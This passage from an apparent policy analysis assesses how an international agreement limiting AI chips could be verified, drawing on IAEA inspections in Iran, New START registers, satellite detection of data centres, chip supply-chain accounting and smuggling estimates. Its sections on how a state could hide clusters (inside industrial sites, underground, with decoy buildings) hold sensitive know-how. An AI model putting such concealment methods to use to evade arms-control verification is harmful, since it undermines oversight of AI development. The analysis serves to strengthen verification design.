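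The agency could still measure Iran's declared uranium. It inspected Iranian facilities almost daily until June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed several of them and Iran stopped admitting inspectors to the damaged sites. The last estimate of Iran's uranium enriched to 60% was 440.9 kilograms, which is more than ten significant quantities by the agency's measure. IAEA director general Rafael Grossi has warned that this could be enough for as many as ten bombs, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. Inspectors are supposed to verify this material every month, according to JNS's *IAEA ‘can’t provide any information’ on Tehran’s enriched uranium*.

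They still had not done so seventeen months after the first strikes. Grossi wrote in a report of 13 November 2026, quoted in The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, that the agency "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion". The agency also did not know where another 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium was. Iran had declared a further enrichment plant at Isfahan, but the agency did not know exactly where it was or whether it held nuclear material. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* reports that inspectors had planned to visit the plant on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began. The IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September 2026, but the referral had not restored access by November.

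None of this proves that Iran moved anything. In June, Grossi described a "widespread impression" that the stockpile was still where it had been before the war. The agency learned at once that its record had a gap, which is useful because other governments know they can no longer rely on the old figures. But they can't tell whether Iran has diverted material or is only refusing to cooperate.

A similar gap in inspections would be harder to recover from with chips. Inspectors who returned to Iran and found all 440.9 kilograms of uranium could weigh and analyse it, which would largely settle what had happened to it. But if they returned to a data centre after a year and found every chip in its rack, they still wouldn't know what the chips had computed in the meantime. The draft's fallback of switching the chips off wouldn't help, because inspectors who have been shut out can't confirm that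 the chips are off.

A government could also use wartime damage to hide chips. It could report that an air raid had burned 3,000 of them, and inspectors would have to find the remains or accept the claim. This is a good reason for the draft's rule that chips stay on the register until somebody has certified their destruction, although the rule doesn't help inspectors work out which chips are under the rubble.

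The Iranian government accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for attacks, and The Business Times points out that military action followed IAEA findings twice in 18 months. Scher and colleagues consider it an advantage of centralisation that other states could more easily disable the chips. A government that fears an attack would see this as a reason to stop reporting its chips' locations to any register, and it would be most tempted to stop in a crisis, when other states most needed the information.

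### Inspection quotas under START I and New START

The nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow show how a register can work between rivals when both want it to. Under START I, in force from 1994 to 2009, the two sides exchanged lists of their missiles, launchers and bombers every six months, with the locations of each. A separate confidential agreement covered coordinates and site diagrams. Mobile missiles, which were the easiest to count twice or miss, carried unique identifiers. The main routine inspections had a combined quota of 28 a year.

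New START replaced it in 2011. It extended the identifiers to every intercontinental missile, submarine-launched missile and heavy bomber, so each side could follow individual weapons between facilities. Most changes had to be reported within days, and the two governments exchanged more than 25,000 notifications by early 2023. The quota fell to 18 inspections a year, with up to ten at bases with deployed weapons and up to eight at sites such as storage and repair facilities. Once the inspectors had named a site, the host had to stop moving weapons at that site.

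At a missile base the host told the inspectors how many warheads each deployed missile carried, and the inspectors then chose one missile to check. If one missile in ten had carried more warheads than declared, ten such checks in a year would have had a 65% chance of finding a false entry. That chance is modest, but a state violating the limits would have had to avoid detection year after year, and both governments could also compare the lists with satellite images.

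A chip register would need far more visits than the 18 a year allowed under New START. That treaty limited each side to 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers, whereas a large AI power may have millions of chips. If inspectors chose 18 of 60 declared sites at random each year, any given site would have a 30% chance of a visit that year. Article VII of the MIRI draft avoids this by requiring continuous verification at declared sites, which is closer to the INF Treaty's permanent inspection posts. The IAEA monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, which suggests that the number of sites is manageable.

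New START also shows how a working register can decay. Both sides stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the United States withheld data in response. By the time the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, without a successor, neither side had inspected the other for almost six years. Vladimir Putin had offered to observe the numerical limits for another year if the United States did the same, but the offer did not restore inspections, and Donald Trump called for a new treaty instead.

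After the expiry, neither government had a legal duty to exchange data or admit inspectors. Each could still check much of the data last exchanged by watching the other's silos, submarine bases and airfields by satellite. If an agreement on chips lapsed in the same way, satellites would still show the data centres, but not how many of the registered chips were still inside.

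## Finding large data centres from outside

A register and its inspectors cover only the sites that a state has declared. Other states have to find undeclared sites from outside, but large buildings full of AI chips are hard to disguise. A site with 100,000 chips uses more power than a small city, so it needs high-voltage lines and a substation. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, which rows of outdoor cooling machines have to remove. Construction usually involves a year or more of earth-moving and lorry traffic, and in the United States it also produces permits, tax agreements and press releases.

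The MIRI researchers' commentary on the *If Anyone Builds It* website estimates how hard data centres of different sizes are to find. They consider data centres with 100,000 chips easy to find and those with 10,000 probably fairly easy. They say the difficulty is unclear at 1,000 chips, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. These estimates are judgements rather than measurements, but they can now be partly tested against public evidence.

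### How much power each size needs

An H100 uses up to 700 watts, and the rest of the server, the network and the cooling add to that. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates the power and computing capacity of data centres from public evidence. Its *Methodology* multiplies chip power by 1.74 to account for servers and networks, a factor derived from a newer Nvidia rack, and by a further 1.2 to 1.4 for cooling and other losses at peak load. If the second factor is 1.3, each H100 needs about 1.6 kilowatts. This is close to the 1.5 kilowatts per chip at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, which has about 200,000 chips and an expected capacity of 300 megawatts (MW).

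Newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has 1,019,000 H100-equivalents on 824 MW before cooling. Huawei's chips are much less efficient. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a campus in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 MW. At the other extreme, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* projects 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 MW by late 2028, at a site that now has 199,000 on 237 MW. The table applies the same cooling factor to all of them. (Epoch AI compares chips by their 8-bit speed, so its H100-equivalents can differ slightly from those in the MIRI draft.)

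| Computing capacity | H100 | Abilene's chips, 2026 | Horinger's chips, 2026 | Omaha's mix, projected for 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100-equivalents | 160 MW | 105 MW | 270 MW | 57 MW |
| 10,000 | 16 MW | 11 MW | 27 MW | 6 MW |
| 1,000 | 1.6 MW | 1.1 MW | 2.7 MW | 0.6 MW |
| 100 | 160 kW | 105 kW | 270 kW | 57 kW |
| Largest cluster below 10 MW | 6,300 | 9,500 | 3,700 | 17,600 |

The ladder would therefore be more stable if measured in megawatts rather than chips. If satellites can reliably find sites of 10 MW or more, they can find a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents today, but might miss a cluster of 17,000 in two years. The table also suggests that a secret Chinese cluster of Huawei chips would need about 2.6 times as much power as an equally capable one built from smuggled Nvidia chips.

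### What optical and thermal images show

Optical satellites photograph sites from above. In these images, Epoch AI's analysts look for cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators and a substation, which together distinguish a data centre from a warehouse or factory. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains that most such features are recognisable when each pixel covers 50 centimetres or less. Recognising the small fans on air-cooled chillers requires pixels that cover less than 30 centimetres. A building with lorries at loading bays and no cooling equipment is usually a warehouse.

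These images are most informative before the roof goes on. The foundations can show how many rows of racks the owner plans to install. In April 2025, the developer of a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures were complete. Images from that month show that builders had not finished the foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. A government that suspects a building can also check years of archived images to see how it was built.

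Once the building is finished, an optical image can't show the chips. Clouds may block the view, and some cooling equipment is indoors. Scher and Thiergart's doubt that satellites could tell AI data centres from other kinds now looks slightly too pessimistic for large sites, because AI chips produce so much heat in a small space. Epoch AI concluded that two of the three zones at Horinger had enough cooling for AI work and the third did not.

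Thermal satellites measure heat, so they can help show whether a building is in use. Scher and Thiergart point out that a working data centre may stay within a narrow temperature range all day, because its chips run constantly. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) calls infrared imaging particularly promising for finding concealed sites.

There is still little public evidence that thermal imaging from satellites can find large AI data centres. In December 2025 the satellite company SatVu released a thermal image of a data centre in Rockdale, Texas, in which each pixel covers 3.5 metres (SatVu 2025). It shows the cooling systems and substations at work. But SatVu sells such images, and it chose a large site whose location was already public. The site also belongs to a bitcoin mining company, so it is a good example of a building that gives off similar heat without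 training any AI. SatVu launched another satellite with this resolution in March 2026, and the Federation of American Scientists lists its use on data centres as a subject for future research.

### What Epoch AI has found

Epoch AI's database of data centres is the best public test of how much outsiders can find without spies or inspectors. At its launch in November 2025, it covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By September 2026, it covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of capacity, according to *AI data centers*. The estimate for 3 December 2026 was 46%, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%.

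The half missing from Epoch AI's list is not necessarily hard to find, because Epoch AI concentrates on the largest sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. It acknowledges that many data centres below 100 MW could together hold significant capacity. The total is estimated from chip sales, and as long as its interval is this wide, verifiers cannot infer from the list how much capacity is still missing.

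The analysts often begin with news reports, company announcements or other databases. For example, they learned of Amazon data centres in Mississippi from a report in *The New York Times*. They searched images of the county for freshly cleared land, then recognised the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana. A secret project would try to avoid leaving such initial clues. But while looking for a Meta site in Ohio, the analysts also found Amazon and Microsoft sites they hadn't known about, so a systematic search of images can sometimes find data centres without an initial clue.

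To estimate a site's capacity, analysts identify the type of cooling equipment, count the units and fans, and measure the fans. A statistical model based on hundreds of products converts these figures into cooling capacity. From that they work out the power available to the computers, and then the number of chips, using whatever is known about which chips the owner buys.

Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Where it could compare its cooling model's results with another figure, they were between 77% and 118% of that figure, although it had used some of the same data to adjust the model. Larger errors occur when analysts misidentify the equipment. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Some Amazon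 buildings have no obvious external fans but can house tens of thousands of chips.

An error of 40% would be acceptable for deciding whether to visit a building, but it is much too large for checking a register, because a site declared at 100,000 chips could hold 30,000 more without clearly contradicting the images.

Coverage of China is far weaker. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a chart of Epoch AI's data, shows that only three of the 86 sites were Chinese. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* estimates from Epoch AI's separate data on chip owners that China has about 11% of world AI capacity, measured by power. There are far more buildings to search. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) counts 633 hyperscale and large data centres in China in 2023, though many of them presumably do no AI work.

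Analysts at Epoch AI, who knew where to look, used satellite images to follow the Horinger campus from the clearing of the land in October 2023. They inferred that the first building was running by June 2025, partly because some of its cooling fans left coloured streaks in the images. Many satellites record each colour at a slightly different moment, so moving objects blur into separate colours. Water vapour above the cooling towers and cars parked outside also suggested this. But Epoch AI had help that a hidden site wouldn't provide. Construction had begun with an official ceremony, and the analysts also relied on company disclosures and a reported figure for how full the racks were.

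### Where detection gets harder

Outsiders can track large data centres that nobody is hiding, which supports the top of the MIRI ladder. The most detailed analysis of the lower rungs is *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares what satellites and power records would reveal about data centres of four sizes. It assumes that 10,000 H100-equivalents need about 10 MW.

A data centre of that size needs cooling towers or large chiller plants, but its chips and servers fit into a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so an array of towers beside a small building is suspicious. A state could make the site look much more ordinary by putting the same chips in one corner of an old factory and using the factory's own cooling towers.

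A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 fits into a 12-metre shipping container, with outdoor units of a kind found on 43% of American commercial buildings. Sharper images wouldn't help much, because little about the outside of these sites is distinctive.

The only test Koopmanschap and Barten cite used a program by Joshua Clymer that classifies satellite images. The program recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. They caution that this is a single open-research analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

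The program must also avoid flagging too many other buildings. If a country had 200,000 large industrial buildings and the program wrongly flagged 1% of them, analysts would have to investigate 2,000 false alarms, perhaps to find one hidden site. The Federation of American Scientists similarly warns that even data centres of 50 to 100 MW or more may look too generic to find from scratch, and describes automated detection as mostly conceptual at present.

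Electricity records offer a separate check, because data centres tend to use power steadily day and night, while most commercial buildings use less at night. But smelters, paper mills, chemical plants, cold stores and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, with a combined capacity of over 10,000 MW. An inspector would therefore have to narrow down any list of possible data centres drawn from electricity records.

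Scher and colleagues propose combining power monitoring with challenge inspections, so that inspectors could visit a user whose consumption looked anomalous. Whether this is practical depends on how many such users there are. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably an undercount. Ten teams each making two visits a week could inspect 1,000 sites in a year. The same estimate gives 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW, which could take these teams up to 30 years to inspect. The United States alone may have millions of other businesses with a steady load of around 0.1 MW.

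Visits are therefore a good way to rule out look-alikes when searching for data centres of 10,000 H100-equivalents, but not for those of only 100. They also depend on site access and electricity records, both of which a cheating state controls. Foreign intelligence services might steal grid data, but they could not be sure that it was complete.

### How a state could hide a large site

Deliberate concealment makes even large data centres harder to find. A state could install 10,000 H100s at an existing industrial site, where the substation, cooling plant and traffic would already have an explanation. The largest American cryptocurrency mines use up to 500 MW, and the chips would add only about 3% to that. Satellite images and power records would then both fail to reveal the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten treat the two methods as independent, which is reasonable for a data centre that nobody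 is hiding, but not when a government has chosen the site to defeat both.

AI chips could also be hidden inside a declared data centre. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) lists secret rooms, areas that supposedly contain no chips, and ordinary server rooms where AI chips are "hidden in plain sight". Satellite images would show nothing unusual. Inspectors could use what the IAEA calls design information verification, comparing a building with its plans, preferably during construction.

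On-site generators would keep a cluster out of the grid's records, but running 10,000 H100s on diesel would take nearly 100,000 litres a day, or about three road tankers. Gas from a pipeline would avoid the tankers, but turbines have exhaust stacks that are visible from above. In April 2025, photographs from a chartered aircraft showed 35 gas turbines at Colossus, although xAI's permits covered only 15. Aircraft can take much sharper pictures than satellites, but a state can refuse them entry to its airspace. On-site power is also becoming common at legitimate data centres, so turbines alone would be weak evidence of a hidden one.

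A data centre built underground still has to get rid of its heat, which a state might pipe into a river. The 16 MW from 10,000 H100s would warm a river with a flow of 100 cubic metres a second by only about 0.04°C once the water had mixed, though a thermal image might show a warmer patch at the outlet. The sea could absorb far more heat. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) accepts that data centres that are underwater or otherwise well hidden would be hard to find with images and similar methods.

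Scher and Thiergart note that intelligence services already have ways to detect underground construction, so building a data centre underground to hide it also risks discovery. Sensors can also pick up vibrations from cooling machinery, but somebody has to place them nearby, so they are better for confirming a suspicion than for searching a country. Intercepting network traffic is unlikely to help much, because a training run's heavy traffic stays inside the cluster.

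Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state actively conceals them, although they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They acknowledge that they have not investigated concealment enough and that how much a state could hide is very uncertain. On this evidence, the MIRI ladder is about right for undisguised sites, but too optimistic at 10,000 for a state that plans the deception. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents could complete a 10²⁴ FLOP run in just over a day.

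### Fordow and the treaty rules on concealment

Besides commercial images, governments have national technical means, the satellites and other remote sensing they use to check on one another. They have used these to find carefully hidden sites. The best-known case is Fordow, an enrichment plant that Iran built inside a mountain near Qom. Iran told the IAEA about it on 21 September 2009. Four days later the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced that Iran had been building it in secret, and American officials said they had been watching the site for several years. The plant had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, but none was yet running.

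The IAEA afterwards examined commercial satellite images of Fordow, which showed construction between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006, whereas Iran said work on the plant began in 2007. But tunnels in a mountain could have had many purposes, and the governments that identified the plant never fully explained how they did so. Officials spoke of several sources, which probably included people as well as satellites. Fordow is therefore a precedent for intelligence work as a whole more than for remote sensing alone.

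A data centre of 10,000 chips would in one respect be easier to find than Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow. Centrifuges use little electricity, so Fordow needed far less cooling and power-line capacity. But a state could also put chips into an existing building, without tunnelling for years first. The discovery of Fordow also doesn't show how often hidden sites are found, since nobody can count the ones that never were. Iraq hid most of its nuclear weapons programme from foreign intelligence until after the 1991 Gulf War.

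Fordow also shows that a state may find a secret site and not tell the others. Commercial satellites make it harder to keep such a finding secret. In July 2021 an independent analyst publicly identified a field of missile silos under construction near Hami in western China, according to an article published by the Carnegie Corporation of New York. Good Authority's *Commercial satellites, not U.S. intelligence, revealed China's missile program* raises the possibility that Washington already knew about the silos and expected private analysts to reveal them. Some experts also suspected that China wanted the silos to be seen, as part of a shell game in which an opponent can't tell which ones hold missiles. A state hiding chips could similarly build empty data centres, which would use up inspectors' visits.

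Arms-control treaties protect this kind of observation. In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the SALT I agreement on offensive missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's national technical means or impede them through deliberate concealment. Article IX of START I and Article X of New START repeated both promises. START I also let each side ask the other to display mobile missile launchers and bombers in the open, where satellites could count them.

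*Verification methods for international AI agreements* proposes similar commitments for AI. A ban on interference would transfer easily, because blinding a satellite is the same act whatever the satellite is observing. The ban on concealment would need new wording, because every data centre has a roof and many have ordinary commercial reasons for indoor cooling or their own generators. Earlier agreements allowed for ordinary building practices too: the 1972 texts did not require either side to change its existing construction practices, and New START exempted shelters that protect weapons from the weather. An agreement on AI could instead require states to announce any new site above 10 MW, whatever its purpose, and to leave its cooling and power equipment visible from above. Other states could then treat an unannounced site, or one with this equipment covered, as a breach without having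 to prove that it contained AI chips.

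## Tracing chips through production and sales records

Even if nobody can see a hidden cluster from above, somebody made its chips, sold them and shipped them. Inspectors who know how many AI chips a country has acquired can compare that number with the number it declares. They don't need to know where any missing chips might be. For one country, this test of completeness is a subtraction:

unexplained chips = made + imported − exported − destroyed − declared

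If the records are accurate and the declaration is complete, the result is zero. Suppose a country has made 100,000 chips and imported 2 million, exported 300,000, destroyed 50,000 under supervision and declared 1,740,000. That leaves 10,000 chips, less than 0.5% of those it acquired, and the government has to explain them. (The small holdings that owners may keep outside declared sites would need a line of their own, probably an estimate.)

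Inspectors can do the same calculation for the whole world. Imports and exports then cancel out, which removes two of the least reliable figures. Chips smuggled between countries also stay in the total.

### Records along the supply chain

Very few factories make AI chips. TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, according to the commentary on the If Anyone Builds It website, and probably only two or three of its plants run the process that most AI chips use. Inspectors there could count the wafers, the silicon discs on which TSMC prints processors. A wafer has room for about 60 processors of the H100's size, but some come out defective, and manufacturers don't disclose what share work, so a plant could under-report its output. If a plant made 100,000 wafers and reported that 70% of the processors worked when the true figure was 75%, it could hide 300,000 working processors.

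The memory makers' records would help to expose such a report. Each H100 has five working stacks of high-bandwidth memory, a fast type made mostly by two or three companies, so the 300,000 hidden processors would need 1.5 million stacks. Inspectors could also count chips at the packaging plants, where the processor and memory are mounted together. TSMC does much of this packaging itself, so the memory makers' records are a more independent check. The commentary suggests starting with memory and processor production, then following the chips through packaging, testing and server assembly.

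After packaging, the chips go to many more companies. Nvidia sells most of its chips to firms that build servers, so Scher and colleagues would collect several years of sales records from both the chip designers and server makers such as Dell, Lenovo and Supermicro. They argue that even a classified government project probably bought its chips through a traceable channel. Ownership is fairly concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. But the other 29% was nearly 6 million H100-equivalents, and many of its owners are small or obscure.

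Customs records are less precise. Nvidia classifies its AI servers under code 8471.50 and its accelerators under 8473.30, but Tom's Hardware points out that the codes alone cannot distinguish AI servers from cheap laptops. The records are more useful when two countries record the same trade. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers this consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Part of the gap could instead come from countries treating goods in transit differently.

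This comparison was possible because China published its import figures. A state hiding chips from an agreement could falsify its figures, and the test would then depend on the exporting country. Malaysia's trade minister said in March 2025 that Washington had asked his government to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, according to Fortune (2025).

Scher and colleagues propose that foreign inspectors spot-check sales data. These checks would show whether individual entries are true, but the subtraction needs complete totals. Governments and companies would therefore have to give inspectors more commercial information than the draft implies, including full customer lists for several years.

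### What a 1% error means

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025. If inspectors could account for 99% of them, the other 200,000 would still be more than a large training run needs. The table shows what the unaccounted-for chips could do if the error were larger or smaller, using the same assumptions about speed as before.

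| Share unexplained | H100-equivalents | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,000,000 | 17 minutes | 6 days |
| 1% | 200,000 | 1.4 hours | 29 days |
| 0.1% | 20,000 | 14 hours | 10 months |
| 0.01% | 2,000 | 6 days | 8 years |
| 0.001% | 200 | 58 days | 80 years |

An account that is 99% accurate could miss enough chips to complete a frontier training run in a month, even though it would be excellent by most commercial standards. To rule out a hidden stock of 10,000 chips, inspectors would have to account for 99.95% of all chips. Scher and colleagues rate supply-chain tracking as very useful to foreign verifiers even for clusters of 16 chips. That seems too optimistic for checking totals, since 16 chips are less than one millionth of the total stock, but sales records might still lead inspectors to a particular buyer.

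The stock is also growing quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales for all of 2026 grew at that rate, the stock would pass 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year, and a 1% error would be half a million H100-equivalents.

Public estimates are much less accurate than this test requires. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most of the 90% confidence intervals span a factor of about two. Epoch AI is most confident about Nvidia, whose sales it estimates by dividing revenue by average prices. That method gave sales of 2.54 million Blackwell chips, then Nvidia's newest generation, up to October 2025. Epoch AI acknowledges that figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, amount to 3 million. The difference is equivalent to more than a million H100s. In April 2026 Epoch AI also corrected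 a double count of some of Oracle's chips, which had inflated its world total by another million or so, about 5%.

Inspectors with access to company ledgers should do much better than analysts who work from revenue, but they would still have to account for chips that are between owners or waiting for installation. Epoch AI thinks only 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, which leaves 4 to 8 million in warehouses, in transit or in unfinished data centres. A state could claim that some of its missing chips were among them. Inspectors would need to fix one date for all the accounts and then follow every delivery still open on that date.

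Retired chips cause a similar problem. Epoch AI does not subtract them, because they are a small part of a fast-growing total. But nobody would have supervised scrapping before the agreement began, so if owners had scrapped even 1% of the stock by then, inspectors could not easily tell the scrapped servers from hidden ones.

Nuclear inspectors have a name for this kind of remainder, "material unaccounted for", or MUF. For one plant over one period, they calculate it as

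MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

where the closing stock is what they actually measure. At plants that process uranium or plutonium as liquid or powder, MUF is rarely zero, because measurements are imprecise and some material sticks inside the equipment. Inspectors therefore compare MUF with the measurement error they would expect. A figure within that range is not evidence of theft, but it can't rule out a theft small enough to fit inside the range.

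Japan's Tokai reprocessing plant shows how much material can go unaccounted for. In January 2003 the Japanese government disclosed that the plant had recovered 206 kilograms less plutonium over 25 years than its records implied. The shortfall was about 3% of the total, but about 25 times the 8 kilograms that the IAEA treats as a significant quantity. A later review reduced it to 59 kilograms. Nobody found evidence that anyone had diverted plutonium.

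Chips should be easier to account for than plutonium because they are separate objects. When the IAEA counts sealed fuel assemblies, the material unaccounted for (MUF) should be exactly zero, and a single missing assembly calls for an investigation. Chip accounting could meet this standard if somebody recorded every serial number from the factory onwards. But companies have already sold millions of chips, some through several resellers. The records for these chips are probably incomplete, and any discrepancy may be hard to interpret for years.

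### Chips that smugglers have already moved

The best evidence of how many chips can go missing from the records comes from American export controls, which have banned the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's.

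Epoch AI based this figure on two estimates, one from the export side and one from the Chinese side. The first started with alleged cases from indictments and news investigations, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI lowered that total to account for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have arrived, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000. The second estimate multiplied the number of black-market sellers by the number of chips each might sell in a year, and allowed for buyers who avoid such sellers. Its median was about 700,000.

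The result depends heavily on how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI's central guess, influenced by studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that investigators find a quarter of all smuggling, but it considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. Before the other adjustments, the listed cases would imply about 350,000 smuggled H100-equivalents if investigators had found 80% of the total, and 2.8 million if they had found 10%.

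Other estimates are in a similar range. Researchers at the think tank CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied that sellers had about 100,000 H100s in stock in December 2024. They called these data patchy and probably unreliable. Their central estimate was that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in total in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk later estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. Scher and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million H100s.

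This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI adapted the CNAS method for its count of sellers. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, used somewhat different evidence, including Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data. It identified three routes through which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach Chinese users, including direct purchases by universities and research institutions.

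Two cases account for about 90% of the computing capacity on Epoch AI's list. One is the alleged Supermicro scheme with the dummy servers, at roughly 141,000 H100-equivalents. The other concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, according to reporting that Epoch AI quotes, but Nvidia could catalogue only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Applying the accounting test to this one company left about 50,000 chips unexplained. The gap doesn't prove that the chips went to China, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none did.

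The other court cases are much smaller. One plea agreement involved 1,776 H100s, which are believed to have reached China. Prosecutions are also slow. Epoch AI notes that the indictment in the Supermicro case came long after the US Commerce Department put a hold on shipments to the buyer. If all 141,000 H100-equivalents had gone into one hidden cluster, they could have completed a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about six weeks.

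Smuggling might become easier to control if the United States and China agreed to account for every chip, because both governments would then have a duty to stop it. Selling chips that the United States has banned from export is currently legal in China, so Chinese sellers can advertise them openly. Under an agreement, they would stop advertising, and investigators would lose one of their best sources.

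The agreement would also have to deal with the chips already in China. If the Chinese government declared them, the world account would balance, although the accounts of Malaysia or Singapore would show a shortage. But the government would hesitate to declare them if doing so helped American prosecutors or led Washington to demand the chips back. An amnesty for chips declared by a fixed date would remove much of that risk and make it harder to excuse chips that turned up later.

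### Why chips made in China are harder to count

Smuggled chips at least appear in a foreign company's production records, but a chip that a Chinese factory makes for a Chinese customer may never appear in any record outside China. Inspectors would then have to rely on the state they are checking for the number of chips made.

Epoch AI's methods reflect this difference. It can estimate Nvidia's output from quarterly revenue and check it against the company's statements. For Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, it combines outside analysts' estimates. For the smaller Chinese firm Cambricon, it can draw on an annual report that lists the units produced and sold across all product lines. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) used Epoch AI's data on Chinese computing clusters and cautioned that the figures are lower bounds, because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure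 is opaque. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* expresses the hope that the US government secretly has a credible estimate.

Chinese output is still small. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% by 2028 if it can't obtain foreign memory. But if Nvidia sold 15 million H100-equivalents in a year, 4% would be 600,000, and an estimate that was wrong by a third would be off by 200,000. Outsiders also don't know what share of the processors from Chinese factories work, or how much memory Chinese firms stockpiled before the United States restricted its export.

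Foreign production records can be misleading too. In 2024 TSMC stopped supplying a Chinese customer after a processor it had made for that customer turned up in a Huawei AI chip. TSMC's records would have given the correct number of processors but the wrong user.

China would have similar doubts about the United States. Google and Amazon design AI chips largely for their own data centres, so many of these chips are never sold to an outside buyer. Epoch AI is least confident in its estimate for Amazon's chips. It estimates that Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI computing capacity, but a Chinese analyst would have to rely on Google's accounts for much of that figure or reconstruct it from the accounts of Google's suppliers.

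Inspectors would need to be inside the factories in both countries to verify domestic production. They could count new chips leaving the packaging line, but they would have to reconstruct past output from old production records.

### How inspectors reconstructed South Africa's uranium

The IAEA did this kind of reconstruction in South Africa in the early 1990s. During the previous decade South Africa had secretly built six nuclear weapons, using highly enriched uranium from a pilot plant at Valindaba. The plant produced its first highly enriched uranium in 1978 and closed in February 1990. The government then dismantled the weapons, melted down the uranium and returned it to the country's Atomic Energy Corporation. South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and brought a safeguards agreement into force that September, but did not mention the weapons.

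South Africa gave the IAEA a list of its nuclear material on 30 October 1991, and inspectors began visiting in November. Weighing and analysing the uranium on the list would show whether the entries were correct. It was harder to determine whether the plant had ever produced more than was listed, and the member states had specifically asked the agency to verify that the inventory was complete.

Inspectors approached this by accounting for the uranium-235, the isotope a weapon needs. Enrichment only concentrates the uranium-235 already in natural uranium into a smaller product, leaving behind a large quantity of depleted uranium, known as tails. The amount of uranium-235 that entered the plant should therefore equal the total in the product, the tails and the waste. The inspectors compared these figures with more than a decade of the plant's accounting and operating records.

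In September 1992 the agency reported that it had found no evidence of an incomplete inventory, but the calculations at first showed an apparent discrepancy in the uranium-235. A balance of this kind is very sensitive to errors in the tails. If operators misjudged the uranium-235 content of 500 tonnes of tails by only 0.01 percentage points, the account would be out by 50 kilograms, twice the IAEA's significant quantity for highly enriched uranium.

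On 24 March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk told parliament about South Africa's nuclear weapons. The IAEA added nuclear-weapons specialists to its team, and they visited the former weapons workshops and the test shafts in the Kalahari desert. They also checked the records of uranium sent to the weapons programme and returned from it. The government had kept these records, although it had destroyed most of the technical documents on the weapons. It had offered inspectors access to any place at any time, within reason, and they could question people who had worked in the programme.

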